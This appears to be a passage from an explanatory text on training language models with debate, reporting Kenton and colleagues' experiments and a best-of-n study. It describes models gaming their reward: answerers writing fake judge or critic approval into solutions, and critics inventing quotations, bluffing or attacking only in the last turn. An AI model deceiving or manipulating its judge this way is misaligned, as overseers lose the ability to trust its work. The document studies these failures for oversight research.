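The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. With direct acceptance, the judge voted on the solution without hearing from a critic. With true answers, the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. For debate and direct acceptance, the researchers used the reference answers only to measure the results.

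After training, a developer would keep only the answerer's first solution. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever the facts. The critic may even lie, as long as the answerer ends up giving better answers.

### Past the judge

| | Validation problems solved |
|---|---|
| The judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Model trained on direct acceptance, at its best | 72.6% |
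| Model trained with debate, at its best | 74.7% |
| Model trained on true answers, at its best | 77.3% |

The model initially scored slightly below the judge. Training only on the judge's approval, even without a critic, raised the model's score to almost six points above the judge's. The judge could evidently recognise some correct solutions that it would not have found in a single attempt.

Debate added about two points. The performance gap recovered, with direct acceptance as the baseline and true answers as the ceiling, is:

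(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 0.45

The 45% that Kenton and colleagues report measures what the critic contributed, because it is calculated from the score of the baseline model, which already scored higher than the judge. If we measure from the judge's score instead, direct acceptance covers 56% of the distance to the ceiling and debate covers 76%.

The figures combine three runs of direct acceptance and four of debate, but the ceiling comes from a single run, so the 45% is a rough estimate. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher. They acknowledge this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

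They also used the reference answers to find each run's best point. A developer without reference answers couldn't do this, so what happens after that point matters a great deal.

### After the peak

Under direct acceptance, the reward kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell. This is overoptimisation, which Kenton and colleagues call reward hacking. The judge's verdicts also became less reliable, although the judge itself hadn't changed. To measure reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts are always right and 0 if they are unrelated to the truth:

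(a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

Here a and b are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and c and d are the same for wrong solutions. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.61. If the judge later accepts 68 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, its approval rate has risen from 72% to 95%, but the coefficient has fallen to 0.15. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

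The model learned to win approval crudely, by writing remarks into its solutions as if they came from the judge or a critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by the 60% mark almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The model reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. It added that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic easy to follow, although no critic took part. The judge accepted the answer.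 But the model had assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The secretary may have typed it before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all possible piles gives the correct answer, 704.

With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training but didn't fall. The answerer didn't develop the tricks seen under direct acceptance, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

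Even a short criticism could be useful. In one problem, the answerer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that at the limit, an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one real solution. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed with the critic and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, but the judge checked the solution and accepted it.

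Slower learning may partly explain why accuracy held up longer under debate than under direct acceptance. The learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, was a quarter of the rate used for direct acceptance, and about half of the training examples went to the critic. But the model had stopped improving well before the end, so the steady accuracy isn't just the early part of a slow rise. To see whether the two roles were still changing, the researchers matched answerers and critics from different points in training. They found no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

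Simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster overoptimisation than having it vote on one. Requiring short, numbered steps gave a lower peak and then a faster decline.

Persuading the judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems, while the reward earned by the model trained on approval fell less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. A trick that works on a few training problems could therefore work on many others.

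### A weaker judge and a longer debate

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it could seldom solve a problem by itself. Overoptimisation came sooner, but debate slowed it, and adding a round in which the answerer replied to the critique slowed it further. Training with the weakened judge and the extra round produced a model nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a single critique.

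The extra round gave no advantage in early tests with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that further exchanges made little difference when they tested debate without training, but they left open whether replies would matter during training. Here, replies did matter during training, but only with a judge that couldn't check much alone.

Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations and accused the answerer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. In the extra round, the answerer replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge looked at the mathematics more closely after reading both sides, and the answerer's first solutions improved.

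### Critics that fool the judge

In the first trials without a word limit, the critic began making much longer arguments and soon won almost every debate. The judge tended to believe the longer argument. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed, and they expect this to be the normal result of training with debate unless the rules restrain the players.

The critic has an advantage because it can fit its attack to a finished solution, whereas the answerer has to prepare for any attack. Word limits reduced this advantage enough for training to work, but they also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake, so the judge may miss it.

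Instructions did little to restrain the critic. In most runs, its instructions were to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so at first, but rarely did late in training, because confirming a solution earned it no reward. A critic instructed from the start to attack ended up behaving the same way.

The reward could also override bad instructions. The researchers told the answerer to give wrong but convincing answers, and in one early solution it wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, apparently because solving a problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. Its peak accuracy was about the same as usual. Kenton and colleagues point out, though, that an instruction is a mild test, and that a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change.

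At about the same time, another team trained models on debates about mathematics, with a Qwen model as both answerer and critic, and a weaker judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, whether or not it had found a mistake. In longer debates, it first called the solution correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the answerer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the answerer's accuracy kept rising.

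The answerer can still learn from such a judge. If the judge accepts 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions but still rewards them four times as often as wrong ones. As Elasky and colleagues note, rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one rewards a mistake. But if the critic wins whatever the answerer writes, so that the judge accepts, say, 1% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, the answerer has nothing to learn from. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the trials without a word limit.

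### Knowing the truth and getting it across

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training. The critic might have reached the limit of its ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, or it might have identified some correctly but failed to convince the judge. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues kept the answerer fixed and trained critics using the reference answers.

The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when its reward depended on its own classification of each solution, but it improved only slowly when the reward depended on whether the judge reached the correct verdict. So the critic could learn to recognise the truth more easily than to persuade the judge of it. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely, or that its verdicts were too erratic, for the critic to learn from them.

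The judge was harder to persuade because it had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a faulty argument can still end in the right number. After the critic exposed a bad step, the judge might have to solve the problem itself to be sure, which is much of the work that debate is meant to save.

### Choosing the best attempt instead of training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper substitute for training, which cost about $500 per problem. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 programming tasks, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. It also wrote 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker Qwen model judged these debates. The researchers then applied best-of-n selection, as Gao and colleagues had done, using the judge's ratings to choose among the solutions and raising n from 1 to 20.

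When the judge saw only the solutions, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on the visual puzzles but lowered it on the programming tasks. Adding a critic prevented this drop and also improved the proofs. Letting the answerer reply helped further with programs and puzzles, but on proofs it increased approval while lowering accuracy.

However, choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. In a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them. If that also holds for training, a developer could use a fixed critic and avoid the risk of teaching it to fool the judge.

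A correct verdict can rest on faulty reasoning, as it did for one program written for a task about a random walk. In the simplest disputed case, a walker starts in the middle of three points in a row and moves to a random neighbour at each step, and the task is to find the average number of steps needed to visit both ends. The program's formula gave 6. One critique also gave 6, and the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. A second critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more on average. The judge was therefore right to reject the program, but was convinced by a critique that was also wrong.

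### Why the results differ

Kenton and colleagues found that the critic had to be trained, since early runs with a fixed critic did no better than direct acceptance. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that a fixed critic was almost as good as an optimised one. The strength of the optimisation may explain the difference. Choosing the best of 20 solutions gives a KL divergence of only about 2 from the original model, by the formula for best-of-n selection, and full training usually goes further. A model trained against a fixed critic for long enough may also learn what the critic misses. Best-of-n selection treats each problem separately, so the model can't learn a trick on one problem, such as impersonating the judge, and then use it on the others.

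The two teams that trained models on mathematics agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both studies, critics learned to fool the judge, though Kenton and colleagues prevented the worst of this with word limits. Kenton and colleagues also trained on harder problems. The other team's model and judge had nearly mastered their task before training, so that team limited the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues think this difference in starting points matters because their own model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

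In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, a quotation from the story, which the judge couldn't see, could settle the question without any reply from the other side. A judge of mathematics can already see the whole problem, so a critic can help only by finding a mistake or pointing it out.

### What the test leaves out

The judge's votes only determined which of the model's attempts it learned to repeat. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, most of the ability to produce correct solutions came from the model's earlier training. The experiment doesn't show that a weak judge could take a model far beyond what it had already learned.

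Training with debate also levelled off 2.6 points below training on true answers, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. Better debate rules might close the gap, or this judge may accept the remaining mistakes no matter what a critic writes in 150 words.

Competition problems have definite answers, and everything needed to check a solution is in the problem. Many important tasks lack both features. Kenton and colleagues plan to try debate on tasks without definite answers, possibly using a more powerful model's judgement in place of reference answers. This would test how closely a model trained by a weak judge can match a stronger judge's opinion, but both judges might make the same mistake.

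In terms of the physician example, the experiment tested consequences that the judge had not noticed. The critic had no hidden records to reveal and no unexplained pattern to report. If a critic claimed that hospital records show a dangerous interaction between paroxetine and pravastatin, a physician who couldn't see them would be in much the same position as the weakened judge, which couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one.
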